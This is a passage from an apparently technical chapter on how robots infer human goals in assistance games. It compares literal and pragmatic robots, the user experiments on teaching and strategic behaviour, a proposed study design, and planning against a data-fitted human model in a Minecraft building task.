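The literal robot always crosses the grass, so it earns ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 with either human. With a pedagogic human, the pragmatic robot crosses exactly when crossing is allowed, so it earns ½ × 3 = 1.5. With a literal human, the pragmatic robot takes an unnecessary detour half the time that crossing is allowed, so it earns ¼ × 3 = 0.75.

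### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan prove that the four payoffs have the same order in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff. From highest to lowest, with ties possible, they are:

1. $U(H_1,R_1)$: pedagogic human, pragmatic robot
2. $U(H_1,R_0)$: pedagogic human, literal robot
3. $U(H_0,R_0)$: literal human, literal robot
4. $U(H_0,R_1)$: literal human, pragmatic robot

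The proof compares each payoff with the next:

- $U(H_1,R_1)\ge U(H_1,R_0)$ because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so no other robot earns more with her.
- $U(H_1,R_0)\ge U(H_0,R_0)$ because $H_1$ is an "improving response" to $R_0$, which Milli and Dragan define as a strategy that earns at least as much with $R_0$ as the human's previous strategy did.
- $U(H_0,R_0)\ge U(H_0,R_1)$ because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$.

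A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust to a wrong guess about the user. The same proof applies further up the sequence, to a human who adapts to $R_1$ and a robot that adapts to her.

The proof doesn't require the human to be rational or find the best way to teach, as long as her attempts to teach don't leave the pair worse off than if she had acted literally. The requirements for the robots are much stronger. Each must be the best possible response to the human it was built for, and real users of that kind must behave as the designer's model predicts. If the designer has the wrong $\beta$ or the wrong prior, or uses a planner that only finds approximate solutions, the inequalities about the robots can fail.

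A user who teaches badly can also break the ranking. In the last section's reversed code for paperclips and staples, the human makes paperclips when she wants staples. Let her be $H_1$ and let $R_1$ be the robot that reads her correctly. In the theorem's order, the four payoffs from that section's table are 68.28, 23.87, 69.00 and 24.00. Each human still does best with the robot built for her. But the literal robot misreads the reversed code, so $H_1$ earns only 23.87 with it. A literal human earns 69.00 with the same robot, and even with $R_1$ she earns 24.00, slightly more than $H_1$ does with the literal robot. Milli and Dragan's conclusion therefore fails here. The user is trying to communicate, but her strategy is not an improving response.

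### Which robot to build

The two mistakes that the theorem compares differ in both the user and the robot, but a designer can choose only the robot. The pragmatic robot is at least as good as the literal one for a pedagogic user, and the reverse is true for a literal user. The better choice therefore depends on how many users of each kind there are.

In the grass example, let $q$ be the share of users who are pedagogic. The pragmatic robot earns more on average if

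$$1.5q + 0.75(1-q) > 1, \quad\text{so}\quad q > \tfrac13.$$

For any other game, let $G = U(H_1,R_1)-U(H_1,R_0)$ be what the pragmatic robot gains with a pedagogic user, and let $L = U(H_0,R_0)-U(H_0,R_1)$ be what it loses with a literal one. It is the better choice when

$$q > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The theorem guarantees that neither $G$ nor $L$ is negative, but it does not determine which is larger. In the grass example, $G$ is 0.5 and $L$ is 0.25. Treating a pedagogic user as literal therefore loses twice as much payoff as treating a literal user as pedagogic, even though it leaves the pair with a higher payoff (1 instead of 0.75). A designer who wants to know the loss from a wrong assumption needs $G$ and $L$, because the ranking of payoffs does not show it.

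The ranking does support a worst-case argument for the literal robot. The literal robot does worst with literal users, and under the theorem's conditions the pragmatic robot does too. With those users, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one. A designer who cares most about the users the robot serves worst should therefore choose the literal robot, although it does worse by $G$ with each pedagogic user.

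The break-even share also depends on the stakes. Suppose crossing gains $g$ if grass is allowed and loses $c$ if it isn't. If $g$ is more than $2c$, the same calculation gives a break-even share of $1-2c/g$. With $g = 10$ and $c = 1$, the pragmatic robot is better only if more than 80 percent of users are pedagogic, because an unnecessary detour now gives up a large gain. If $g$ is less than $2c$, the literal robot also detours after seeing the human on the pavement, so the two robots behave the same way.

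The two robots also behave identically after a second walk, even with the original payoffs. If the human takes the pavement twice, the literal robot's probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/5, which is too low for it to cross. Both robots therefore cross only if they have seen her on the grass at least once, and earn 1.5 with a pedagogic human and 1.125 with a literal one. The pragmatic robot needs an extra rule for someone who takes each route once, because its model assigns this zero probability. A designer who can let the robot watch a little longer may therefore not have to choose between the two.

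Milli and Dragan also allow $U$ to measure how often the robot guesses the goal correctly, instead of how much reward the pair earns. By that measure, the two robots are equally good from the first walk. Both guess "forbidden" after seeing the human on the pavement, so both are right every time with a pedagogic human and 75 percent of the time with a literal one. They differ only in how sure they are, which affects the robot's trip, and therefore the reward, but not its guess, so this measure misses the difference.

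### Users who teach some of the time

Some users might teach only some of the time. In the grass example, this doesn't change the average. If a third of users always teach, or every user teaches a third of the time, the robot sees people on permitted grass two-thirds of the time, which is the break-even point.

In longer demonstrations, the robot's accuracy depends on how pedagogic behavior is distributed across users and steps. Milli and Dragan simulated users who walked across a grid of colored tiles to show a robot which of three colors were safe. When 70 percent of users were pedagogic and the rest literal, the pragmatic robot identified the safe colors correctly 90 percent of the time. When every user followed the pedagogic model with probability one half at each step, it was right 97 percent of the time. Apparently, a few pedagogic steps in each demonstration were enough for the robot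 to identify the colors, whereas a user who never taught could mislead it throughout.

The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed between these populations, which is consistent with the worst-case argument, but it was still lower than the pragmatic robot's. The pragmatic robot was no longer more accurate when real people gave the demonstrations, as the next section explains.

### Four humans and four robots in the kitchen

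Fisac and colleagues report only pairs in which the robot is right about how the human acts. In their kitchen with four recipes, the pedagogic pair scored 97 percent at $\beta = 5$, while the literal pair scored 46 percent. We would also need to know how a pedagogic human does with a literal robot to tell how much of that gain comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation.

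Malik and colleagues tested the mismatched pairs as well, in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. They simulated four humans, who were either pedagogic or literal and either made no mistakes or were Boltzmann-rational. They then paired each human with four robots, one built for each of them. The pedagogic human and her robot come from solving the game with the methods described earlier. The table gives the share of trials in which the pair made the right dish:

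| Actual human | Robot built for pedagogic, no mistakes | Robot built for pedagogic, Boltzmann | Robot built for literal, no mistakes | Robot built for literal, Boltzmann | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.754 | 0.939 |
| Pedagogic, Boltzmann | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 | 0.914 |
| Literal, no mistakes | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.699 |
| Literal, Boltzmann | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 | 0.407 |
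| Average | 0.765 | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.664 | |

For the two humans who make mistakes, the four payoffs follow the theorem's ranking: 0.969, 0.752, 0.484 and 0.409. The theorem didn't guarantee the full ranking, because the pedagogic human here is responding to a pragmatic robot. Her strategy could have confused a literal robot, but she did much better with the literal robot than a literal human did. $G$ is 0.217 and $L$ is 0.075, so the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than about 26 percent of users are pedagogic.

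One result for the two humans who make no mistakes contradicts the theorem. A literal human succeeded 74.3 percent of the time with the pragmatic robot and 69.8 percent with the literal robot built for her. If the literal robot were the best response to her, no other robot could have a higher expected score with her. Either the difference is due to chance or the literal robot is not a best response.

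Chance could explain the difference of 0.045 between the two figures. Malik and colleagues report spreads of 0.46 and 0.45, which are about the standard deviation of a single trial that succeeds 70 percent of the time. These spreads therefore describe how much individual meals vary, not how precisely the experiment measured the averages. The paper doesn't give the number of trials. With 100 trials per pair, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06, which is larger than the difference itself. A difference of this size would reach two standard errors with about 800 trials per pair.

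An approximate planner could also have produced a literal robot that wasn't quite optimal. This seems less likely because the exact method solved a kitchen with three ingredients in seconds, but Malik and colleagues don't say which planner they used for this table. Whatever the explanation, it would be a mistake to cite these two numbers as evidence that pragmatic robots are better for literal users.

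The human's behavior made much more difference than the robot's. Averaged over the four robots, pedagogic humans succeeded 94 percent of the time when they made no mistakes and 91 percent when they did, while literal humans succeeded 70 and 41 percent of the time. Averaged over the four humans, the best and worst robots were only 10 points apart, and three of the robots were within half a point of each other.

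We can also split the gain from replacing a literal pair with a pedagogic one into two steps, first making the human pedagogic and then making the robot pragmatic. Without mistakes, the first step provides the whole gain of 30 points, because a pedagogic human already succeeds every time with a literal robot. With mistakes, the gain is 48.5 points, of which the first step contributes 26.8 and the second 21.7.

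The robot built for a literal human who makes mistakes failed a quarter of the time even with a pedagogic human who made none, probably because it treated some of her clear signals as possible errors. It was the best partner for the human it was built for, but even that pair succeeded less than half the time.

Malik and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 20 kinds of human. These included humans with $\beta$ set to 1 or 5, humans who acted at random 1 or 10 percent of the time, and humans with a habit of waiting, created by an extra reward of 0.25 for each wait. Again, the pairs did much better when the human was pedagogic, and her mistakes did less harm.

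These comparisons probably overstate what a designer could gain by encouraging users to teach, because the simulated pedagogic human gets her strategy from a solver. The averages also give each robot and each human equal weight, which would not match any real group of users.

### When the learner matters more

In another simulation, the learner's method made more difference than the teacher's. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained one simulated robot arm to teach another how to put three blocks into any of 35 arrangements. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together and the teacher wants to show that blue belongs next to green. If it moves the blue block to the green one, the learner can't tell whether blue was meant to go near green or near red. A pedagogic teacher moves the green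 block to the blue one instead.

The learner guessed the goal of each demonstration, and the teacher told it whether it was right. It then practiced reaching the goal it had guessed. The scores below multiply the share of goals it inferred correctly by the share of goals it could reach:

| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
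| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, replacing only the learner raised the score from 0.15 to 0.52, while replacing only the teacher raised it to 0.31. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, replacing the teacher made slightly more difference than replacing the learner.

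The pragmatic learner also did better than the literal one with a literal teacher, at every number of demonstrations. This doesn't contradict $U(H_0,R_0)\ge U(H_0,R_1)$, because the theorem requires the literal learner to be a best response to the literal teacher, and here it isn't. Neither learner models its teacher. Each infers the goal by considering what it would have done itself, using a policy that it is still learning. The learner that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call pragmatic gets an extra reward during practice when it can recognize its own goal from its own movements. This makes it better at inferring goals, but unlike a pragmatic robot in Milli and Dragan's sense, it doesn't assume that the teacher is pedagogic.

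The theorem can therefore help a designer check a robot. If a pragmatic robot clearly outperforms a literal one with users who really are literal, the literal robot can be improved, because a true best response to those users would have done at least as well as the pragmatic robot.

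## Testing how people act towards a robot that learns from them

The choice between a literal and a pragmatic robot depends on how users behave, and a simulated human only behaves as programmed. Experiments with real people show that they act differently when someone is learning from them, but not always in the way a pragmatic robot's model predicts.

### Doing a task and showing it

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked whether people carry out a task differently when they are demonstrating it. In the second of their two experiments, 60 people recruited online moved through a small grid toward a goal. White tiles were always safe. Each of the other colors (orange, purple and cyan) could be either safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous tile lost the participant 2 points. That makes $2^3 = 8$ possible reward functions, and $\theta$ is the list of safe colors.

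All participants began as learners. For each of the eight reward functions, they worked out which colors lost them points in one grid, then used that knowledge in another. The experimenters then told them which colors were safe and divided them into two groups. The "Do" group earned points for their own routes. The "Show" group did too, but the experimenters also told them that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

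The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group wandered over the safe colors and often went back and forth between them:

| Average per participant | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colored tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on colored tiles, after reaching the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

After excluding two people with missing data, the researchers found that all three differences were significant (p < .01). The groups earned about the same number of points for their own routes (p = .80), so teaching did not measurably reduce the points demonstrators earned. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much reward people would give up to teach, as the human does in the paperclip and staple game when she makes one of each.

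In the other experiment, people walked to one of three goals. Reaching the goal was enough to reveal it, but the Show group still favored routes that revealed it early. For two of the goals, they entered from the side that better revealed the goal in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the Do group. The Show group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which Ho and colleagues' model of teaching had not predicted.

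The researchers also fed the routes from the colored grid to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered the rewards more accurately from the Show group's routes. So an algorithm that isn't designed to account for teaching can still benefit from it.

The experimenters asked the Show group to teach and paid them by results, which gave them a reason to teach that many users lack. Their learner was also another person, and they knew what a learner in this task would need to see because they had just been learners themselves. The experiment shows that people can teach this way under these conditions, but not that a robot's users will do so unprompted.

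### Two robots watching the same people

Milli and Dragan used the routes from the colored grid to compare a literal and a pragmatic robot. Their literal robot expects a Boltzmann-rational human who cares only about her own points. Their pragmatic robot expects someone who also gets a reward at each step for making the literal robot more confident in the true $\theta$:

$$r'_t = r_t + \kappa\,\big(b_{t+1}(\theta) - b_t(\theta)\big).$$

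Here $b_t(\theta)$ is the literal robot's probability for the true reward function before the step, and $\kappa$ sets how much the human cares about teaching. The values of $\kappa$ and the other parameters came from a later paper by Ho's group, which chose them to match human demonstrations. The pragmatic robot's model of teachers was therefore already fitted to human behavior. After watching a route, each robot guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions.

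From most to least accurate, the pairs were:

1. Literal robot, Show group
2. Pragmatic robot, Show group
3. Literal robot, Do group
4. Pragmatic robot, Do group

As the ranking theorem predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot did with people who weren't. The theorem also ranks the pragmatic robot with a pedagogic human first, but here that pair came second. The difference between the top two pairs was not significant, so the data don't establish that the literal robot is better for people who teach. But they give no reason to build the pragmatic robot either, since the estimate of $G$, the last section's symbol for the gain from using it with pedagogic users, is slightly below zero. If that estimate is right, the pragmatic robot would not be the better choice however many users were pedagogic, at least when judged by the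 accuracy of its guess.

The pragmatic robot beat the literal one with simulated humans, as expected, so the real teachers must have differed from the model of them. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the Show group were not really teaching, and they checked which of the two models described each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the Do group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of the Show group. With about 30 people in each group, the second figure has a standard error of about 8 points. The last section's simulation of a mixed population takes its 70 percent from this result.

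They also fitted a model in which each person chooses at every step between a pedagogic and a literal action. For the Show group as a whole, the model fitted best when the probability of a pedagogic action was 0.5. But even a probability of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than 0 or 1, probably because the purely literal and purely pedagogic models each give almost no probability to some moves that people make. A single such move makes a pure model fit the whole route badly, and mixing in a little of the other model prevents this. The mixture's good fit is therefore only weak evidence that people alternate between teaching and not teaching.

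The best probabilities for individual people varied widely and tended to be close to 0 or 1. When Milli and Dragan simulated each person with their own probability, the pragmatic robot was right 90 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when they used the same probability for everyone.

This individual variation explains only part of the result. With an accuracy of 90 percent, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, but with real people it didn't. People must have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan consider this the better argument for the literal robot, because it held up against departures they had not anticipated. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one small grid and one model of teaching.

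Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed new participants demonstrations from earlier work and told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. These human observers learned more from routes that were made to teach, and also learned more when they believed a route was made to teach. So pragmatic interpretation can work on human demonstrations, and the trouble seems to lie in the robot's particular model of how people teach.

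### Why better prediction can mean worse inference

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a model that predicts people better, the step-by-step mixture, but the robot's accuracy did not improve. They then proved that predicting people better can make a robot worse at inferring their goals.

Suppose we have $n$ observations of people whose goals we know. Observation $i$ is an action $x_i$ by someone with goal $\theta_i$, and a model $m(x \mid \theta)$ gives the probability of each action for each goal. The model's predictive likelihood is the probability it assigns to the actions, given the goals:

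$$\mathcal{L}_X(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} m(x_i \mid \theta_i).$$

Its inferential likelihood is the probability that a robot using the model and Bayes' rule assigns to the goals, given the actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Theta(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_m(\theta_i \mid x_i), \quad\text{where}\quad P_m(\theta \mid x) \propto p(\theta)\,m(x \mid \theta).$$

A robot uses its model for the second purpose, but researchers usually choose models by the first.

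Their proof is an example with two goals, three possible actions and nine observations. The prior $p$ gives each goal probability one half.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed with goal $\theta_1$ | 2 times | 1 time | never |
| Observed with goal $\theta_2$ | never | 2 times | 4 times |
| Model 1, goal $\theta_1$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, goal $\theta_2$ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
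| Model 2, goal $\theta_1$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, goal $\theta_2$ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, so no model can predict these data better. Its predictive likelihood is $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3 \approx 0.0033$, four times Model 2's likelihood of $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5 \approx 0.0008$.

To infer goals, only the three observations of $x_2$ matter, because under both models $x_1$ proves the goal is $\theta_1$ and $x_3$ proves it is $\theta_2$. Model 1 considers $x_2$ equally likely for either goal. It therefore gives the true goal a probability of 1/2 each time, and its inferential likelihood is $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. Model 2 takes $x_2$ as evidence for $\theta_2$. It gives the true goal a probability of 1/3 once and 2/3 twice:

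$$\mathcal{L}_\Theta(m_2) = \tfrac13\cdot\left(\tfrac23\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 0.148.$$

The worse predictor is therefore better at inferring goals. (The preprint prints the exponent as 3 instead of 2, apparently by mistake. That would give 0.099 and contradict the claim.)

In this example, six of the nine observations come from people with goal $\theta_2$, but the prior assumes that the goals are equally common. Milli and Dragan don't discuss this mismatch. Model 2 exaggerates how strongly $x_2$ points to $\theta_2$, which happens to compensate for the wrong prior. If we correct the prior on $\theta_2$ to 2/3, Model 1's inferential likelihood rises to 0.148 and Model 2's falls to 0.128. So if a robot misreads people, its designer should check the prior before concluding that the model of behavior is wrong.

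A model can predict behaviour better than another but infer goals worse, even when its prior over goals is right. Suppose two goals are equally common, 80 percent of users take the route that fits their goal, and 90 percent walk slowly whatever their goal is. One model has the walking speeds right but treats the route as a coin toss, and a second has the routes right but treats speed as a coin toss. The first predicts better, giving what people do an average probability of 0.36 (geometric mean), compared with 0.30 for the second. But the first leaves the probability of the true goal at 0.5, while the second raises it to an average of 0.61.

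Something similar may have happened in the colored grid. A model can predict teachers' actions well by capturing how much they loop and linger in general, and still be wrong about which loops point to which colors. A safer way to test a human model is to have the robot use it to infer the goals of people whose goals the experimenters know, then score those inferences or the resulting reward. Training a model directly for this is harder, because each inferred probability depends on the model's predictions for every possible goal.

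### A pilot study with informed users

Malik and colleagues tested their kitchen robots in a pilot study with 12 people aged 18 to 25, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant worked with two virtual robots, one built from the optimal solution of the CIRL game and one that used IRL. Every game had three ingredients and two time steps, with the robot moving first, so nobody could finish a dish without the robot's help. Participants played one game with each robot for each number of possible recipes from two to five. The researchers balanced the order in which participants used the robots.

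Across all games, the CIRL robot got more dishes correct, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .08). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the CIRL robot did significantly better with five. The interaction between robot type and number of recipes was also significant (p = .002). Nine of the 12 participants found the CIRL robot easier to work with, and ten preferred it. Participants also rated it higher for fluency, contribution, trust, capability and predictability.

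The comparison with five recipes used only 12 games per robot. The appendix describes the evidence as strong, but the main text calls the pilot very preliminary, which seems more accurate.

A bigger problem for anyone who wants to know about ordinary users is that the experimenters told every participant the key fact about the robot's strategy. Participants heard that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could. They also knew which one they were working with. The experimenters did this so that people could adapt and have the best chance of success, but the pilot had no group who hadn't been told. The labels may also have influenced the ratings, since participants knew which robot was supposed to pay attention to their hints.

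Many participants said they behaved much the same with both robots. One explained that she always chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If most people did this, both robots were working with pedagogic humans. The pilot would then give a more favorable estimate of $G$ than the colored grid did, but no information about $L$, the loss when a pragmatic robot is paired with a literal user.

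The two studies' findings about $G$ can both be correct. With two steps and three ingredients, there are few ways to teach, so a sensible person will probably find the one the solver found. There are many more ways to teach in a grid where the person can loop and linger as long as she likes.

### Changing behavior without a request to teach

The coffee drinker in the first section had a reason to fill in a form about her tastes only if she thought about what the machine could do for her later. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of foresight in 750 people using a music player. Participants first listened as they would at home. Before a second session, the experimenters gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. Half the participants had been promised personal recommendations at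 the end, while the rest knew only that the researchers would use their behavior to study musical preferences.

The player behaved the same way whichever description people were given, so differences between the groups had to come from what people believed. Those told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. People who expected recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure from people who didn't. Cen and colleagues argue from this that participants were not just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

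In a survey afterward, nearly half the participants said they did such things on their own platforms. Some ignored songs they liked to keep the algorithm from recommending too many similar ones. A literal robot would infer the opposite of what these users want it to learn.

Cen and colleagues define a strategic user as someone who chooses the best behavior given how she believes the algorithm works, whether or not she is right. This is the same idea as the human who acts on an expected plan $\hat\sigma$ while the robot follows another one. The experiment is good evidence that such users exist and that a description of a sentence or two can change what they do. It does not show how users form their beliefs when nobody describes the algorithm to them.

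People may also demonstrate something other than their usual preferences. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) describes five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a few dollars and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university. Participants who believed they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. A robot that took these choices literally would infer that people care more about fairness than they do in ordinary play. Whether that is an error depends on whether the robot should copy how people behave or act as they would like it to.

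The change persisted after the experimenters told participants that their choices were no longer training anything. People who have acted as teachers may therefore not go back to acting as literal humans, which matters for any study that puts the same people in both roles.

Users sometimes act around a robot without trying to teach it or earn reward. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, let 40 non-experts in a public space operate a robot that added toppings to ice cream. The participants approached the task in several ways, and made mistakes partly because the robot was hard to steer and partly because they were trying things out. Someone who moves the arm to the left to see what happens reveals nothing about which topping she wants. Both the literal and the pragmatic robot would treat the movement as evidence about her goal, or at best as a random slip. Yu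 and colleagues suggest asking people what percentage of the task is complete. In their tests, these reports identified behavior that was unproductive but harmless.

### What people learn from using a system

We might expect users to discover a system's strategy as they use it. Chatbots offer a lot of data on how users phrase requests, but very little on what users think the system infers.

Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from spelling out the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. They suggest that users have revised their idea of how much a system can work out from a short request. If so, a detail missing from a prompt is weaker evidence in 2025 than in 2023 that the user doesn't care about it, because she may expect the system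 to fill it in.

The two samples may contain prompts from different people, so the shift could also reflect a change in who was using ChatGPT. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) separated these explanations for Microsoft's Bing Copilot by following about 12,000 apparently new users for up to six months in 2024. Individual habits hardly changed, with the complexity of a person's messages rising by 6 to 10 percent and the share of completed tasks by 0 to 2 percent. Changes in the user population as a whole were about three times as large, mainly because later users differed from earlier ones. Differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large, and heavy users already stood out in their early conversations.

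Hicke and Tomlinson also cite related work on another collection of chats, which concluded that people's ways of expressing themselves settle within the first three to five conversations. This would mean that users do most of their learning about a system very early, if they learn about it at all. But message length and task type are coarse measures. A user could form a much better idea of what the assistant infers from her without writing longer sentences, and she had less reason to rely on the inferences of a 2024 assistant than on those of current ones.

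A smaller study, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), did find steady change within the same people. Participants used a companion chatbot for 14 days, and their opening messages became 3.37 percent shorter each day, or more than a third shorter over the two weeks. Their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. They may have learned how little they needed to say, or become tired of typing. The chatbot also remembered earlier sessions, so there was less to explain.

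Users' growing confidence in a system is not a reliable sign that they understand it, because with experience they may expect more from it without getting better at predicting what it will do. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, participants in every experimental condition found the chatbot more competent and more useful with each session. They also told it more about themselves.

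Explanations don't always help either. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) compared people whose introduction to an AI writing assistant covered what it does with people whose introduction covered how it works. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions. The second group wrote somewhat fuller instructions, but only in a handful of cases. These results may differ from those for the music player because Cen and colleagues told listeners which of their actions the algorithm would learn from, and listeners can act on that immediately.

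### A test with three groups of users

To measure how much worse a robot does when its users don't know its strategy, a designer has to test the same robot with people who have been told the strategy and people who haven't. A third group, who aren't told the strategy but get to practice with the robot, would show how much of the loss practice removes. The kitchen task with five recipes would suit this test, because there was a difference between the robots on it in the pilot.

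| Group | Instructions | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Told | How the robot will reply to each ingredient, followed by questions to check that they understood | Ten meals with a robot that already knows the recipe |
| Not told | The recipe and the controls | Ten meals with a robot that already knows the recipe |
| Practiced | The recipe and the controls | Ten meals with the robot they will have in the test |

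Half of each group would then work with a literal robot and half with a pragmatic one, for ten meals with new recipes. The warm-up gives everyone the same experience of cooking, so the practiced group's only advantage is its experience with a robot that has to learn. Each person should be in only one group, since Treiman and colleagues' results suggest that people don't easily stop teaching once they have started.

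The instructions for the second group need care. If they mention that the robot learns, the test covers users who know this but not how it interprets their actions. If they don't, it covers users who may not realize they can teach the robot anything. With enough participants, it would be better to run both versions.

The main measure is the reward, here the share of correct meals. Three comparisons matter:

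- The told group minus the group that was not told, with the same robot, gives the loss from not knowing the strategy.
- The practiced group minus the group that was not told gives the part that experience recovers.
- The pragmatic robot minus the literal robot, within one group, shows which robot to build for such users. The designer doesn't have to decide first whether they are literal or pedagogic.

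The test includes new recipes to separate understanding of the robot from memory of past solutions. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) uses a similar check, in which people teach a robot arm before and after it guides them, and then teach it a related task for which they had no guidance. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, found that deliberate training improved novices' teaching by 79 percent on average, and by 64 percent for skills they had not trained on. Ten meals without instruction may produce a much smaller improvement.

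After the last meal, participants should say what they think the robot would do next in several situations. Asking earlier could prompt them to think about the robot's replies when they otherwise wouldn't. Their answers give a rough version of the expected plan $\hat\sigma$, so the designer can check whether someone did badly because she expected the wrong reply or because she expected the right one and didn't use it. The designer could also ask people about recordings. In *Teaching is a Process* (2026), participants watched a cleaning robot or a robot arm learn and answered questions as if they were its teacher, but they could not intervene.

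The test would need far more people than the pilot had. Suppose about 70 percent of meals succeed and users' true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. The test would then need about 70 people in each cell of the design, or 420 for all six, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two cells. It would need about 140 per cell to detect that the loss from not knowing the strategy is 10 points larger with one robot than with the other.

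The analysis should include people who spend a meal or two testing what the robot will do. The Overcooked study removed some games of this kind. In this test, though, someone without instructions learns the robot's strategy by trying things out, and the meals she ruins in doing so are part of the loss the test is supposed to measure.

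## Planning against a model of the human built from data

Designers who have data on how people behave don't have to assume that people know the robot's strategy. They can fit a model of the human's policy to the data and compute the robot's best response to that model.

### From two players to one

This approach is older than CIRL. In 2014, Fern and others described the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which a robot helps a person whose goal is the only thing it cannot see. The person is part of the robot's environment and doesn't choose her actions with the robot in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that this leaves out her incentive to teach, so they made her a second player in CIRL.

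As the section on the generalized update explained, a fixed human policy leaves the robot with an ordinary POMDP. Shah and others showed this for assistance games in 2020, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call the result the assistance POMDP. If the human follows $\pi_H(a^H \mid s;\theta)$, the value of a state and belief is

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a^R} \sum_{\theta,\,a^H} b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s;\theta)\Big[R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\,V(s',b')\Big].$$

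Unlike the coordinator's equation, this one leaves only the robot's action to choose.

Designers also don't have to select an equilibrium. Several robot policies may be optimal, but they all achieve the same expected reward with this human, so designers can use any of them. In the button example, if recordings show that 80 percent of people press blue when they want the blue object, the robot should respond to blue with the blue object. The convention comes from the data, but the recordings have to include what people wanted, because the presses alone are consistent with either convention.

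The human's policy is "fixed" in that it stays the same when designers change the robot's strategy. It can still depend on the past, including what the robot has just done, provided that the hidden state includes whatever the human remembers.

Planning against a model of the human replaces the assumption that she knows the robot's strategy with the assumption that the model is accurate. Suppose she acts once, the robot replies, and the total reward lies between 0 and $U$. If the model misplaces at most a share $\varepsilon$ of her action probabilities for each goal, no robot's expected reward changes by more than $\varepsilon U$ when she replaces the model. The robot that does best with the model therefore earns at most $2\varepsilon U$ less with her than the best robot for her would. Over $T$ steps the bound grows to about $2T\varepsilon U$. With 1,500 steps and an error of one in a thousand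 per step, the bound is about $3U$, which is useless because the loss can't exceed $U$. For long tasks, designers therefore have to test the robot with people.

### A building game with more than 10^400 goals

Laidlaw and colleagues tried this approach on a much larger task than the kitchens. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a human and a robot build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). The human sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, but the robot does not, so $\theta$ is the blueprint. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps, and the two players see each other's actions but cannot talk.

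The reward is

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta),$$

where $d$ is the number of blocks that the players still have to place or break. A correct action normally earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes.) Some help takes little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out a foundation that the human has outlined. Adding the final decorations takes a lot.

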